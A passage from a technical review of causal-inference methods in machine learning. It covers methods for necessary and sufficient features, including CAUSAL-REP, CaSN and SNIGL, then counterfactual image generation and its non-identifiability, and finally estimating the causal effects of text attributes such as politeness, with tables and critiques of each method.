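Wang and Jordan also adapted the algorithm to images without labels. They made altered copies of each image and looked for features that reveal which image a copy came from. They compared this version with contrastive learning, which also trains a network to match altered copies. The test images were digits whose colour and position were both correlated with the digit. Contrastive learning lost accuracy when these correlations exceeded 0.7. Its copies differed in position but not in colour, so it learned to ignore only position. CAUSAL-REP can be used without naming the spurious feature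 in advance, but it needs a factor model that finds the right C.

### Words in reviews

For text, Wang and Jordan labelled Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp reviews as positive if they had four or five stars and negative if they had one or two. They inserted "as", "also", "am" and "an" at random into positive training reviews, which gave these words a correlation of about 0.9 with the rating. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label, ranked the inserted words among the most informative and lost accuracy on test reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP was about equally accurate on test reviews with and without them.

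CAUSAL-REP avoided four words that nobody would call causes, but only some of the phrases it did use are plausible causes. On Amazon they include "love this camera" and "blurry", which could well affect a reader's impression of the review. On Tripadvisor they include "front desk" and "yogurt", and on Yelp two of the five features consist largely of phrases such as "if you like" and "if you want". The ratings also come from the reviewers themselves, which Wang and Jordan's causal graph does not allow.

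They also used three sets of film and book reviews, each with an ordinary test set and a shifted "counterfactual" one:

| Reviews | Ordinary test, logistic regression | Ordinary test, CAUSAL-REP | Shifted test, logistic regression | Shifted test, CAUSAL-REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

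CAUSAL-REP gained 5 to 10 points on the shifted reviews and lost 2 to 23 points on the ordinary ones. On the Kindle reviews, logistic regression would be the better choice for someone who expected shifted data less than about two thirds of the time.

### Training against the worst alternative

CAUSAL-REP learns from a single dataset. Many other methods use data from several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, and look for features whose relation to the label stays the same. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, argue that a predictor relying on such a feature could still fail in a new domain if the feature is only necessary or only sufficient for the label. Pointed ears are necessary for a cat but not sufficient, because foxes have them too. Visible cat's feet are sufficient but not necessary,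 because some pictures of cats do not show them.

Their method, CaSN, computes two sets of features from each image. The first, c, should lead a classifier to the correct label. The second, c̄, is an alternative that should lead it to a wrong one. The "PNS risk" is

P(wrong label with c) + P(correct label with c̄)

One part of the system searches for the c̄ that maximises the risk, while the rest learns to reduce that risk. The two sets of features must be at least δ apart, because a tiny change should not alter what an image shows.

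Yang and colleagues start from the formula for PNS under exogeneity and monotonicity, P(y|c) − P(y|c̄), and try to make both assumptions hold through training. For monotonicity, they add a term M, the probability that c and c̄ lead to the same prediction. They prove that the risk is at most M plus twice the error rate with c, and minimise a version of this upper bound. But M does not measure monotonicity. If c led to the wrong label and c̄ to the correct one for every image, M would be 0 although every case was "harmed". The error term would penalise this outcome, but both terms describe the classifier's predictions, whereas monotonicity is about what label the annotators would have given if the image had been different.

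For exogeneity, they substitute one of three conditions, depending on the causal graph they assume:

- Once the features are known, the rest of the image carries no information about the label.
- The features have the same distribution in every domain.
- Once the features are known, the domain carries no information about the label.

Their basic objective targets the first condition. Extra penalties target the other two and require a record of each image's domain. The first condition can hold without exogeneity. In the animal shelter example, staff photographed friendly dogs on grass more often, and visitors adopted friendly dogs more often. If grass is the only clue to temperament in the photographs, it carries all their information about adoption, so the first condition holds. CaSN's formula would then give grass a PNS of 0.24, although grass has no effect on adoption. Yang and colleagues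 acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover confounding or labels that cause the features.

Features with more than two values also cause a problem. Yang and colleagues define PNS as a weighted sum of PN and PS, where the weights are how often c and c̄ occur with the relevant labels. This works only if every case has one of those two values. In one of their examples, eye size has three equally common values, and the probability that an animal is a cat is 1 for large eyes, 0.5 for medium and 0 for small. They apply the formulas for a yes-or-no cause and get a PS of 3 for large eyes compared with medium, and a PN of 1.5 for large compared with small. No probability can exceed 1, and under their assumptions both values should be exactly 1. The errors cancel when they compute PNS, so they get the correct values of 0.5 for large compared with medium and 1 for large compared with small.

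Yang and colleagues tested CaSN on simulated data in which the label copies one feature with a 15% error rate. Two other features are imperfect copies of that feature, one designed to be sufficient but not necessary and the other necessary but not sufficient. A fourth is spurious. The learned representation's dependence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 for the real cause, 0.65 and 0.67 for the imperfect copies and 0.13 for the spurious feature. When they made the spurious correlation stronger, the spurious feature's score rose to 0.37, while the real cause's barely changed, at 0.91. Without M, the method could not reliably tell the real cause from its sufficient copy. But only the real cause affects the label in this simulator, so changing either copy would not change the label. Yang and colleagues count the copies as causes because they draw the real cause from cases with a given value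 of the copy, without holding any common cause fixed, and the same procedure would count grass as a cause of the label "dog".

The main tests with real images used PACS, which contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. Each method had to classify images from a domain it had not trained on. The table pairs three existing methods with the corresponding versions of CaSN. Ordinary training minimises the average error, IRM is designed to learn features that predict the label in the same way in every domain, and MMD makes the distribution of features similar across domains.

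| Method | PACS, average | PACS, worst domain | VLCS, average | VLCS, worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| CaSN | 86.0% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 64.8% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| CaSN with IRM penalty | 83.5% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 65.7% |
| MMD | 84.6% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 64.0% |
| CaSN with MMD penalty | 85.5% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 65.9% |

The worst-domain figures here are the lowest of each method's four scores, and some differ from the minimums that Yang and colleagues printed. CaSN improved the worst-domain score in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.7 points, and changed the average by between -0.3 and +0.9 points. Many of these differences are no larger than the reported standard errors, which are often around one point. Yang and colleagues took the existing methods' scores from earlier work instead of running all the methods under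 the same conditions.

Their theorem bounds the risk in a new domain by the training risk multiplied by a measure of how different the two domains are, plus a term for images unlike any in the training data. This offers limited reassurance, because calculating either the measure or the added term requires data from the new domain.

### Graphs and classes that arrive in stages

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution*, apply the idea to data in the form of graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The task is to find the part of each graph that determines its label. They assume exogeneity but not monotonicity, and maximise a lower bound:

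PNS ≥ max{0, [P(y|c) − P(y)] / [1 − P(c)]}

Splitting P(y) into cases with and without c turns this expression into P(y|c) − P(y|c'), the lower bound that Tian and Pearl had already given under exogeneity.

Chen and colleagues point out that some labels have no feature that is both necessary and sufficient. Their method, SNIGL, therefore adds a second classifier, which uses features whose relation to the label changes from one domain to another. This classifier is trained on the first classifier's predictions in the new domain, because it has no true labels from there. In their causal graph, these features are effects of the label. They report that SNIGL outperformed the best existing methods on six benchmarks, so a method can do well on shifted data while deliberately using features that do not cause the label.

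Wang and Jordan also worked on a different kind of graph, the causal diagram. *On Learning Necessary and Sufficient Causal Graphs* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) deals with diagrams of many recorded variables, most of which are irrelevant to the outcome of interest. It concentrates on the relevant variables because estimating the whole diagram from limited data can produce many false causes.

By 2026 researchers had applied the idea to systems that learn new classes in stages, such as one group of bird species after another. Many such systems freeze the features they have already learned and add new ones for each group. Zhang, Chu and colleagues observe in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) that each stage may learn only the few cues it needs at the time. The beak may be enough to tell the first species apart but not to distinguish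 them from a similar species added later, and by then the old features are frozen.

The CPNS method replaces an image's new features with altered ones, moved towards nearby examples of a competing class. Training rewards the system if it recognises the class with the original features and penalises it if it still recognises the class with the altered ones. One version of the test covers only the current classes. Another covers all classes and keeps the old features fixed, to check that the new features help separate old classes from new ones.

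The outcome here is the classifier's prediction. Once the classifier and the rule for altering features are fixed, a computer can produce the prediction with and without the change for the same image. Both potential outcomes can therefore be observed, unlike in the case of Ann's headache, so PNS can be calculated by counting, without assuming exogeneity or monotonicity. However, this PNS applies to the classifier and depends on how the features are altered. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements on seven image collections, and on a collection of 200 bird species their method misclassified old species as new ones less often.

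### What accuracy on shifted data shows

Most of this evidence is accuracy on test data that differ from the training data. If accuracy stays high when the correlation between colour and digit is reversed in testing, the predictor cannot have relied much on colour, but this result does not measure PNS.

Suppose, as in Colored MNIST, that 75% of the images that show an 8 and 25% of those that show a 3 are labelled "8". A predictor that recognises the digit perfectly will be 75% accurate whatever the colours, but the PNS of the digit's shape could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. It is 0.75 if a quarter of the images would get the wrong label whichever digit they showed, and the rest would get the right one. It is 0.5 if half of the images would get the right label whichever digit they showed, a quarter would always be labelled "8" and a quarter never would. Changing the colours of the test images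 can't distinguish these cases, because the predictor is equally accurate in both.

A feature can also pass every such test without being a cause. The shadow on a chest X-ray could accurately predict the result of a laboratory test for infection at every hospital without causing that result. Requiring stability across domains rules out features whose relation to the label varies, but it does not rule out symptoms that always accompany the real cause.

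A method can also ignore a spurious feature without using a causal quantity. In the 1,000 photographs of dogs and lawns, someone who had recorded which ones show grass could give the 50 exceptions as much total weight as the other 950. Grass would then be uncorrelated with the label, so using it would do little to improve an ordinary network's predictions. This works only if someone has already identified grass as a problem, whereas CAUSAL-REP is meant to work without that knowledge.

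To show that the probability of causation itself helps, researchers would have to remove it from a method and change nothing else. Yang and colleagues came closest when they dropped M, but they used simulated data. Wang and Jordan compared CAUSAL-REP with methods that do not adjust for C. Their linear objective amounts to finding large coefficients after adjusting for C, so the natural comparison is with an ordinary regression that makes the same adjustment, which their experiments did not include. Even that comparison would test only the predictions. To find out whether a learned feature causes the labels, researchers would have to change the feature in an image and ask annotators to label the result.

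## Images: generating the picture that would have been, 2020 to 2026

To find out whether the lawn in a photograph caused the label "dog", a researcher needs the same photograph without the lawn. A functional intervention is not enough, because it produces a different photograph. Since 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to redraw only the parts of an image that a change in one attribute, such as the lawn, would affect.

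They follow the three steps that Pearl used for the gambler's coin. First, they recover the noise behind the observed picture, which is everything that shaped the picture apart from its recorded attributes, such as the dog's pose and the light. Second, they set the attribute to its new value and recompute any recorded attributes that depend on it. Third, they render the picture again from the new attributes and the recovered noise. Reusing this noise makes the result a counterfactual about this picture, whereas fresh noise would produce some other picture without a lawn.

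Several noise values could usually have produced the same picture. To estimate the lawn's PN, a researcher would collect n photographs that show a lawn and have the label "dog", draw K plausible noise values for each, render every version without the lawn, and ask annotators to label the results. PN is then the share of versions that lose the label:

PN ≈ (1/nK) · (number of versions no longer labeled "dog")

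If the outcome is a real-world event, the researcher must also recover the noise in the outcome. For example, whether someone adopted a shelter dog depended partly on who was looking for a dog that week, and those people must stay the same when the lawn is removed from the dog's picture. The generator also needs training pictures of dogs without lawns, or its rendering is a guess.

### Deep structural causal models

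In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Coelho de Castro and Glocker (2020) replaced the equations of a structural causal model with neural networks. Some of these networks can run backwards to recover the exact noise from a picture. Others, such as variational autoencoders (VAEs), need a second network to estimate it.

Later work mostly improved the pictures. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the main successors. In 2022, Sanchez and Tsaftaris used diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. In 2023, De Sousa Ribeiro and others used a hierarchical VAE, which stores the noise in several layers and so keeps more detail. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) still follows Pearl's three steps but uses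 a newer kind of generator, a flow-matching model.

### Why a realistic picture can be the wrong one

These generators learn to match the pictures in their training data. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) showed that a perfect match does not determine the counterfactual, even with unlimited data, a known causal diagram and no confounding.

Their simplest example has a single number as its outcome. The noise U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome with the cause is U. Without the cause, the outcome could be either U − 1 or −U. Both equations spread the outcomes evenly between −1 and 0, so no data can distinguish them. But a unit observed at −0.2 without the cause would have been at 0.8 with it under the first equation, and at 0.2 under the second.

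If the outcome is a single number that always increases with the noise, the second equation is impossible and every unit keeps its rank, as under Luo and colleagues' assumption of "perfect positive rank". Matching quantiles then gives the counterfactual outcome.

Two numbers have no obvious ranking. Suppose the outcome without the cause is U, which now consists of two independent standard normal numbers, so that a plot of many units forms a round cloud. With the cause, the outcome is U rotated about the centre by some fixed angle. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so every angle gives the same data. Now let y be "the first coordinate is positive". For angles up to 180°, PN is the angle divided by 180°:

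| Angle | What the cause does | PN |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | changes nothing | 0 |
| 90° | replaces the first coordinate with one unrelated to it | 1/2 |
| 180° | reverses the sign of both coordinates | 1 |

Half of the units would have a positive first coordinate with the cause, and half would without it, so Tian and Pearl's bounds also run from 0 to 1. Learning the whole two-dimensional distribution does not narrow them. A generator could use any of these angles and still produce perfectly realistic outcomes.

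Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman extend this construction to any generator whose noise has more than one dimension by rotating the noise for some values of the cause but not others. This includes image generators, whose noise has thousands of dimensions.

They also propose a practical check. After training one generator, they train a second to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first one's. When the outcome was the brightness of a handwritten digit, which increased with a single noise value, any difference between the counterfactuals made the fit worse. When the outcome was two numbers, the fit did not get worse until the difference was about as large as the average change made by the intervention.

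*CEPAE* (2026), which generates counterfactual time series, acknowledges that the impossibility result applies to its own method. It argues that requiring exact identification would invalidate all such work on multidimensional data, and that some applications can tolerate small errors. This argument is fair when someone has measured how large the error could be, but realistic output is not evidence that the error is small.

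### Bounds for the features a user cares about

In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) assume that people have labeled certain features of each image, such as age, gender and hair colour, and know which of these affect which. They prove that even then the data do not determine the counterfactual picture, so they do not seek a single answer for the whole picture.

One reason is that unlabeled features may respond to the change. Suppose that in a collection of portraits, half of the people at every age are smiling. Ageing might have no effect on smiling, or it might turn every smile into a straight face and every straight face into a smile. The portraits would look the same in both cases.

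The other reason applies even to labeled features. In one of their examples, 20% of young men and 40% of old men have grey hair. The user takes a picture of a young man without grey hair and asks how he would look if he were old. The chance that his hair should be grey is a probability of sufficiency (PS), and it depends on how hair colour when young relates to hair colour when old:

| Assumption | Chance of grey hair in the edited picture |
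|---|---|
| Ageing never removes grey hair | 25% |
| Hair colours when young and when old are independent | 40% |
| No one would have grey hair at both ages | 50% |

These are Tian and Pearl's bounds and a value between them. An editor that changes only the signs of age it is told to change would never add grey hair, so it falls outside the bounds. Pan and Bareinboim therefore ask the user to name a "care set" of labeled features, and accept any generator whose edits stay within the bounds for those features. If the care set contains only age and gender, the edited man must stay male, but his hair can be any colour.

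They built such a generator, ANCM, and tested it on coloured digits, some with a blue bar at the top of the image. In their simulation, larger digits were less likely to have a bar. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should leave it red, and should remove the bar with a probability between 0.66 and 1. ANCM stayed within this range in four runs, while all three existing methods fell outside it. One changed the colour because colour and digit were correlated in the data, and another always kept the bar.

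A generator that meets this standard still gives only one rate within the interval. Someone who used ANCM to estimate PN or PS would get a single number and would have to calculate the bounds separately to see how arbitrary that number was.

### Transport maps

Researchers have to exclude the rotation to get a single answer that the assumptions justify. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) shows exactly what they have to exclude for a class of models in which noise and outcome determine each other. Two models that fit the same data give the same counterfactuals if one fixed rule translates the noise of one into the noise of the other. In the rotation example, the rule changes with the cause, because the noise has to be rotated only when the cause is present.

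*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) rules out the rotation by using optimal transport to pair noise values with pictures for each value of the cause. Optimal transport pairs the points of two distributions in the way that minimizes the average squared distance between partners. Under fairly general conditions only one such pairing exists, so the counterfactual is unique once the distribution of the noise is fixed.

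The main theorem assumes no confounding, noise spread evenly over a cube, and a positive density of images throughout a convex region. Real photographs fill only a thin surface in the space of possible images, so they meet the last condition only if researchers add a little random noise to them.

In the rotation example, the outcomes have the same distribution with and without the cause, so this method pairs each outcome with itself. This implies that the cause changed nothing and that PN is 0, even if the true angle is 180°. The pairing is unique because of the method's assumption, not because of the data.

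The answer from optimal transport also depends on the choice of noise distribution. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) constructs a two-dimensional example with two models that both reproduce the data exactly but assume different noise. If the noise is standard normal, a unit observed at (1, 0) without the cause would have been at about (0.85, 0.73) with it. If one noise coordinate is twice as spread out, the same unit would have been at (1, 1).

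Researchers could avoid choosing a noise distribution by transporting outcomes directly from one value of the cause to another. But *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (2026) points out that these direct maps can be inconsistent when the cause has more than two values. For example, changing a dose from none to low and then to high may give a different picture from changing it straight from none to high.

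De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on a problem with known counterfactuals. Each unit is an ellipse, and given one point on it, the method must find the others. The average error was 0.76%, against 607% for a method that Nasr-Esfahany and others tried on the same problem in 2023. An ordinary flow-matching model without optimal transport had an error of 2.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on optimal transport.

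### Using subgroups to find the angle

Braun and colleagues look for evidence about the angle itself. Suppose researchers give everyone a blood test before anyone receives the cause, and people with high results tend to have a positive first coordinate. If the angle is 0°, these people will be on the right of the cloud with or without the cause. If it is 180°, those who receive the cause will be on the left. The test result must be related to the outcome only through the noise. It need not be a confounder, so baseline measurements from a randomised trial will do.

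The more the subgroups differ, the fewer maps fit all of them. In a simulation with a two-dimensional outcome, every counterfactual was possible when there was a single group. Each unit had two possible counterfactuals with two groups and one with four.

They then analysed an HIV trial called ACTG 175, comparing 532 patients on the drug zidovudine with 522 who also took didanosine. The outcome was a pair of immune-cell counts after 20 weeks, and they divided the patients into nine groups by their counts at the start. Three standard assumptions about the map, including optimal transport, passed the test, and their predictions typically differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations.

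When Braun and colleagues deliberately made the maps worse by rotating them, the test clearly rejected every rotation of 30° or more, but none of 10° or less. In the rotation example, an error of 10° would change PN by less than 0.06. The result depends on an assumption the test cannot confirm, that the starting counts are related to the later ones only through the patient's underlying immune status.

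Braun and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for a unique answer. It requires at least one more subgroup than the outcome has dimensions, and the subgroups must differ enough from one another. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so it would take at least 785 subgroups to meet the condition.

### When a hidden cause affects the attribute and the picture

With hidden confounding, researchers do not know how often a feature would appear if they imposed the attribute on everyone. In *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) therefore train a family of generators that fit the data about equally well but make different predictions. They represent the hidden cause as the cluster each picture belongs to, and retrain the generator several times, each time changing the size of the reward for uncertainty about which cluster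 a picture came from.

They tested the method on digits with coloured backgrounds and on celebrity faces, resampled so that a hidden variable affected both the attribute and the feature. The table compares the rates from four generators with the true rates and the widest range the labeled data allow.

| Imposed attribute | Feature | True rate | Bounds from the data | Four generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
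| Digit 0 | Blue background | 0.40 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.49–0.72 |
| Digit 1 | Blue background | 0.60 | 0.42–0.88 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Not young | Heavy makeup | 0.33 | 0.26–0.73 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Young | Heavy makeup | 0.46 | 0.14–0.67 | 0.39–0.51 |

The generators' range misses the true rate in two of the four cases. Chen and colleagues say their method is not guaranteed to cover every possibility, so its range is not a bound. The range is still more informative than retraining a single model. In five runs on the digit 0, ANCM's estimates were all close to 0.58, although the true rate was 0.40.

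These errors carry over to PN, for example when the digit 1 is the cause and a blue background is the outcome. The bounds in the table imply that 42% of pictures show a blue 1 and 28% show a blue 0. With the true rate of 0.40 for the digit 0, Tian and Pearl's lower bound on PN is (0.70 − 0.40)/0.42, or 0.71. The four generators would give lower bounds from 0 to 0.5.

### Scoring pictures that nobody can check

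Outside simulations, no one has the true counterfactual picture to compare with the generated one. Researchers instead check properties that a correct answer should have:

- **Effectiveness:** a classifier can read the new attribute from the picture.
- **Composition:** setting an attribute to the value it already has returns the original picture.
- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and then changing it back also returns the original.
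- **Identity:** the new picture stays close to the original, usually according to LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgments of similarity.
- **Realism:** generated pictures resemble real ones as a group, according to measures such as FID and KID, for which lower is better.

By these standards the methods have improved quickly. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues altered chest X-rays to reflect a different recorded race, then used a classifier to predict race from the altered images. The classifier's score differed from its score on real X-rays by 0.05 points, compared with 8.64 points for the hierarchical VAE of 2023. They warn that such scores are not evidence of causal validity.

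In the rotation example, leaving the cause alone returns the original outcome at every angle, as does adding the cause and then removing it, and the outcomes as a group are perfectly realistic. A model with the wrong angle would therefore pass these checks and still give a PN that is as wrong as possible.

Single scores can mislead in simpler ways. A method that returns the original picture unchanged gets a perfect identity score. When Vishnubhatla and colleagues changed the apparent age of celebrities in photographs, the hierarchical VAE had the best realism score, an FID of 2.2, mainly because it barely changed the pictures.

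### Is recovering the noise necessary?

In November 2026, Vishnubhatla and colleagues asked whether abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps, is worth doing with a pretrained image generator. They distinguish abduction, which infers the noise in a stated causal model, from inversion, which runs a generator backwards to find an input that reproduces the picture. The two are the same when researchers train the generator as part of the causal model. Inversion lacks that justification with a pretrained generator, so experiments have to show whether it is useful.

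Their alternative skips inversion. A causal model first computes the new attributes, as before. The method then adds random noise to the picture and computes two directions in which the generator would move it, one under the old attributes and one under the new. It shifts the picture by the difference between the two directions, averaged over several draws of the noise, and repeats this in small steps. If the attributes have not changed, the difference is zero and the picture does not change at all.

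They compared the two approaches on celebrity faces, using the same ready-made generator, Stable Diffusion 3, for both. They measured effectiveness with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. A lower LPIPS distance means the picture changed less.

| Attribute changed | Effectiveness, with inversion | Effectiveness, without | Distance, with inversion | Distance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
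| Male | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

Skipping inversion kept the pictures much closer to the originals but hardly ever made anyone bald. Vishnubhatla and colleagues think the generator was trained on too few pictures of bald people to make that change.

They then trained a smaller generator themselves and gave both approaches the same amount of computing. This time the approach without inversion was more effective for all four attributes and stayed closer to the original for three. But the generator often produced nearly the same face regardless of who was in the original photograph, and this failure did not show up in either score.

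The last test used three brain-scan slices from each of 91 people. The goal was to enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that grow as brain tissue shrinks, to a size near the top of the observed range. Edits with inversion achieved 82% of the intended change, compared with 47% without it. But 15 of the 273 images failed badly with inversion, and none did without it. After the ventricles were enlarged and then restored, the images were also farther from the originals with inversion, at a distance of 0.43 compared with 0.05 without it.

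Each kind of error would bias an estimate of PN. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses a disease from enlarged ventricles, and a researcher shrinks them in the scan to see whether the diagnosis changes. If the edit shrinks the ventricles only half as much as intended, they may still look enlarged, the radiologist may repeat the diagnosis, and the estimated PN will be too low. If the edit also distorts the surrounding tissue, the diagnosis may change because of the distortion, and the estimate will be too high.

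## Text: the effect of an attribute that the words reveal, 2022 to 2026

Suppose a customer sends a bank a polite complaint and receives a reply within 15 days. Did the polite tone cause the quick reply? A researcher would compare polite complaints with rude ones, but the two kinds may be about different problems. In this invented example, half of all complaints are polite:

| Topic | Share of polite complaints | Share of rude complaints | Quick replies if polite | Quick replies if rude |
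|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing error | 20% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Fraud | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 58% | 62% |

Politeness raises the rate of quick replies by 20 points within each topic. The overall figures don't show this because most of the polite customers are reporting fraud, which takes longer to investigate.

A researcher who knew that topic was the only confounder could adjust for it. In practice, the complaint's length, its clarity or the sum at stake might also be confounders, and nobody has a full list. Adjusting for the whole text would cover all of these, since they are visible in it, but the text also reveals the tone. Given a complaint's exact words, the probability that it is polite is always 0 or 1, so positivity fails, as it did for the film casts.

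### Two numbers in place of a text

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, proposed discarding whatever reveals only the tone. They divide a text into three parts. In a complaint, X_A depends only on the tone, like the word "please". X_Z depends only on other matters, like the date of a payment. X_AZ depends on both, like the choice between calling a missing payment an oversight and calling it theft. With A = 1 for a polite complaint and A = 0 for a rude one, they want to know

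E{ E[Y | X_AZ, X_Z, do(A = 1)] − E[Y | X_AZ, X_Z, do(A = 0)] | A = 1 }

This is how much the reply rate would change, on average, if the tone of the polite complaints changed while the other two parts stayed the same. It excludes any effect of politeness that comes from replacing "theft" with "oversight".

Their theorem has three conditions. The first is a causal graph in which the text contains every common cause of tone and reply. For example, if one bank has both politer customers and faster staff, the text must reveal which bank it is. The second is that tone can still vary once X_AZ and X_Z are fixed. The third is that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, which rules out sarcasm such as "thank you so much for losing my money".

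Under these conditions, two numbers per text are enough for adjustment:

η(X) = [Q(0, X), Q(1, X)]

where Q(a, X) is the expected outcome for text X with tone a. In the invented example, every fraud complaint becomes (0.3, 0.5) and every billing complaint becomes (0.7, 0.9), whether or not it contains "please". Among complaints with the pair (0.3, 0.5), 80% are polite and 20% are rude, so the researcher can compare them.

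To estimate the two numbers, Gui and Veitch train a small language model, DistilBERT, with one output for polite texts and another for rude ones. A third output predicts the tone, but only to stop the model from losing information about confounders during training. They then estimate g, the probability that a complaint is polite given its two numbers, and compute

effect ≈ (1/n₁) Σ_polite [Y − Q(0, X)] − (1/n₁) Σ_rude [g/(1 − g)] · [Y − Q(0, X)]

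where n₁ is the number of polite complaints. The first sum compares the actual replies with those predicted for rude versions of the same complaints. The second corrects for errors in these predictions by checking them against rude complaints, weighted to resemble the polite ones. Each rude fraud complaint gets a weight of 4 and each rude billing complaint a weight of 0.25. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in Q and g, so two errors of 0.1 contribute only about 0.01.

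The weak point is the prediction for a rude version of a polite complaint, because the output that makes it trains only on rude complaints. If "please" never appears in them, the data do not show how the word should change the prediction, just as photographs cannot separate the dog from the grass when the two always appear together. The guarantee for the confidence intervals assumes that the predictions become accurate for polite texts as well.

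Gui and Veitch tested their method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, using simulated outcomes so that the true effect of a positive review was known. They compared it with an earlier approach that uses only the outcome predictions. Across eight settings, the average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.11 with their method and from 0.08 to 0.56 with the earlier approach. Their method had the smaller error in seven of the eight. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the earlier approach.

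They then studied real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, using software to measure politeness. The outcome was whether a complaint received a reply within 15 days.

| Method | Effect of politeness on quick replies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −3.8 points | −6.8 to −0.7 |
| Outcome predictions only | 19.5 points | 19.1 to 19.9 |
| Two-stage method | 20.0 points | 17.1 to 22.9 |

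The sign of the effect therefore depends on the adjustment, and no experiment on these complaints shows whether the adjustment is right. The intervals were too narrow in the tests, so they are probably too narrow here as well.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) averages the effect of an attribute over all possible variations of the rest of the text, instead of only over the polite complaints. If politeness helped fraud victims more than other customers, the two averages would differ, because polite complaints more often involve fraud. Estimating the newer average also requires a good approximation of how the rest of the text varies.

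### Adjusting for a few words

In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (December 2025), Zhang and Cai proposed adjusting for a small set of words. Their problem is slightly different because the text is a confounder and does not contain the treatment. For example, a doctor's notes describe symptoms that affect both the choice of treatment and the patient's recovery. Doctors may treat similar patients differently, so positivity can hold in reality. But a model given the whole note may predict treatment almost perfectly from irrelevant words that happen to accompany it. Its estimated probabilities then approach 0 or 1, and a few patients receive very large weights.

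Their method, CATR, gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 and predicts both treatment and outcome from the weighted words. Training minimises

prediction error + μ · (penalty for using many words) + γ · HSIC(treatment errors, outcome errors)

where HSIC is a measure of dependence that equals zero only if the two sets of errors are independent. The last term is meant to stop the method from dropping confounders. Suppose it drops a symptom that adds 10 points to a severity score, and 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones have that symptom. If nothing else affects the score, the model predicts 8 for treated patients and 2 for untreated ones. Its errors are usually +2 and sometimes −8 in the first group, but usually −2 and sometimes +8 in the second. This difference reveals that something is missing.

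Zhang and Cai point out that the check can detect a problem but cannot rule one out. If severity followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups, but centred higher among treated patients, the errors would have the same distribution in both groups, so the check would find nothing even though the estimated effect would be wrong. The theory behind the check also suits continuous outcomes better than yes-or-no ones, whose errors naturally vary with the predicted rate.

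In tests with real notes and simulated treatments, CATR's combined estimator had an average error of 0.26, compared with 0.32 to 0.47 for three other methods. But selecting words increased the bias when the confounding information was spread over the whole document.

Zhang and Cai applied CATR to intensive-care patients with sepsis, to estimate the effect of intravenous fluids on readmission to intensive care. The table shows the share of treatment probabilities so extreme that they had to be clipped, and estimates of the effect from an outcome model, from weighting, and from the two combined:

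| Information used | Clipped | Outcome model | Weighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records | 8.2% | −0.069 | −0.000 | −0.043 |
| Records and full notes | 24.0% | 0.060 | 0.744 | −0.230 |
| Records and selected words | 0.0% | −0.048 | 0.019 | −0.028 |

With the full notes, one estimate implies that fluids raise readmission by 74 points and another that they lower it by 23. Selecting words brings the estimates close together. Zhang and Cai treat this as evidence of stability rather than accuracy, because the true effect is unknown. The estimates with selected words are close to those from the structured records alone, so the table does not show how much confounding the selected words removed.

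CATR would not directly solve the problem of the polite complaint, because it rewards words that predict the treatment. If the treatment is politeness, "please" is one of those words.

### The representation inside a language model

In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) return to attributes of the text itself. They use texts that a language model has written, or existing texts it has repeated word for word. With an open model such as Llama 3, researchers can record R, the numbers in the last hidden layer as the model produces the text. If the model always chooses the most likely next word, R determines the text exactly, so it contains every confounder in the text. If the model chose words at random, those choices could affect both the attribute and the rest of the text in unknown ways.

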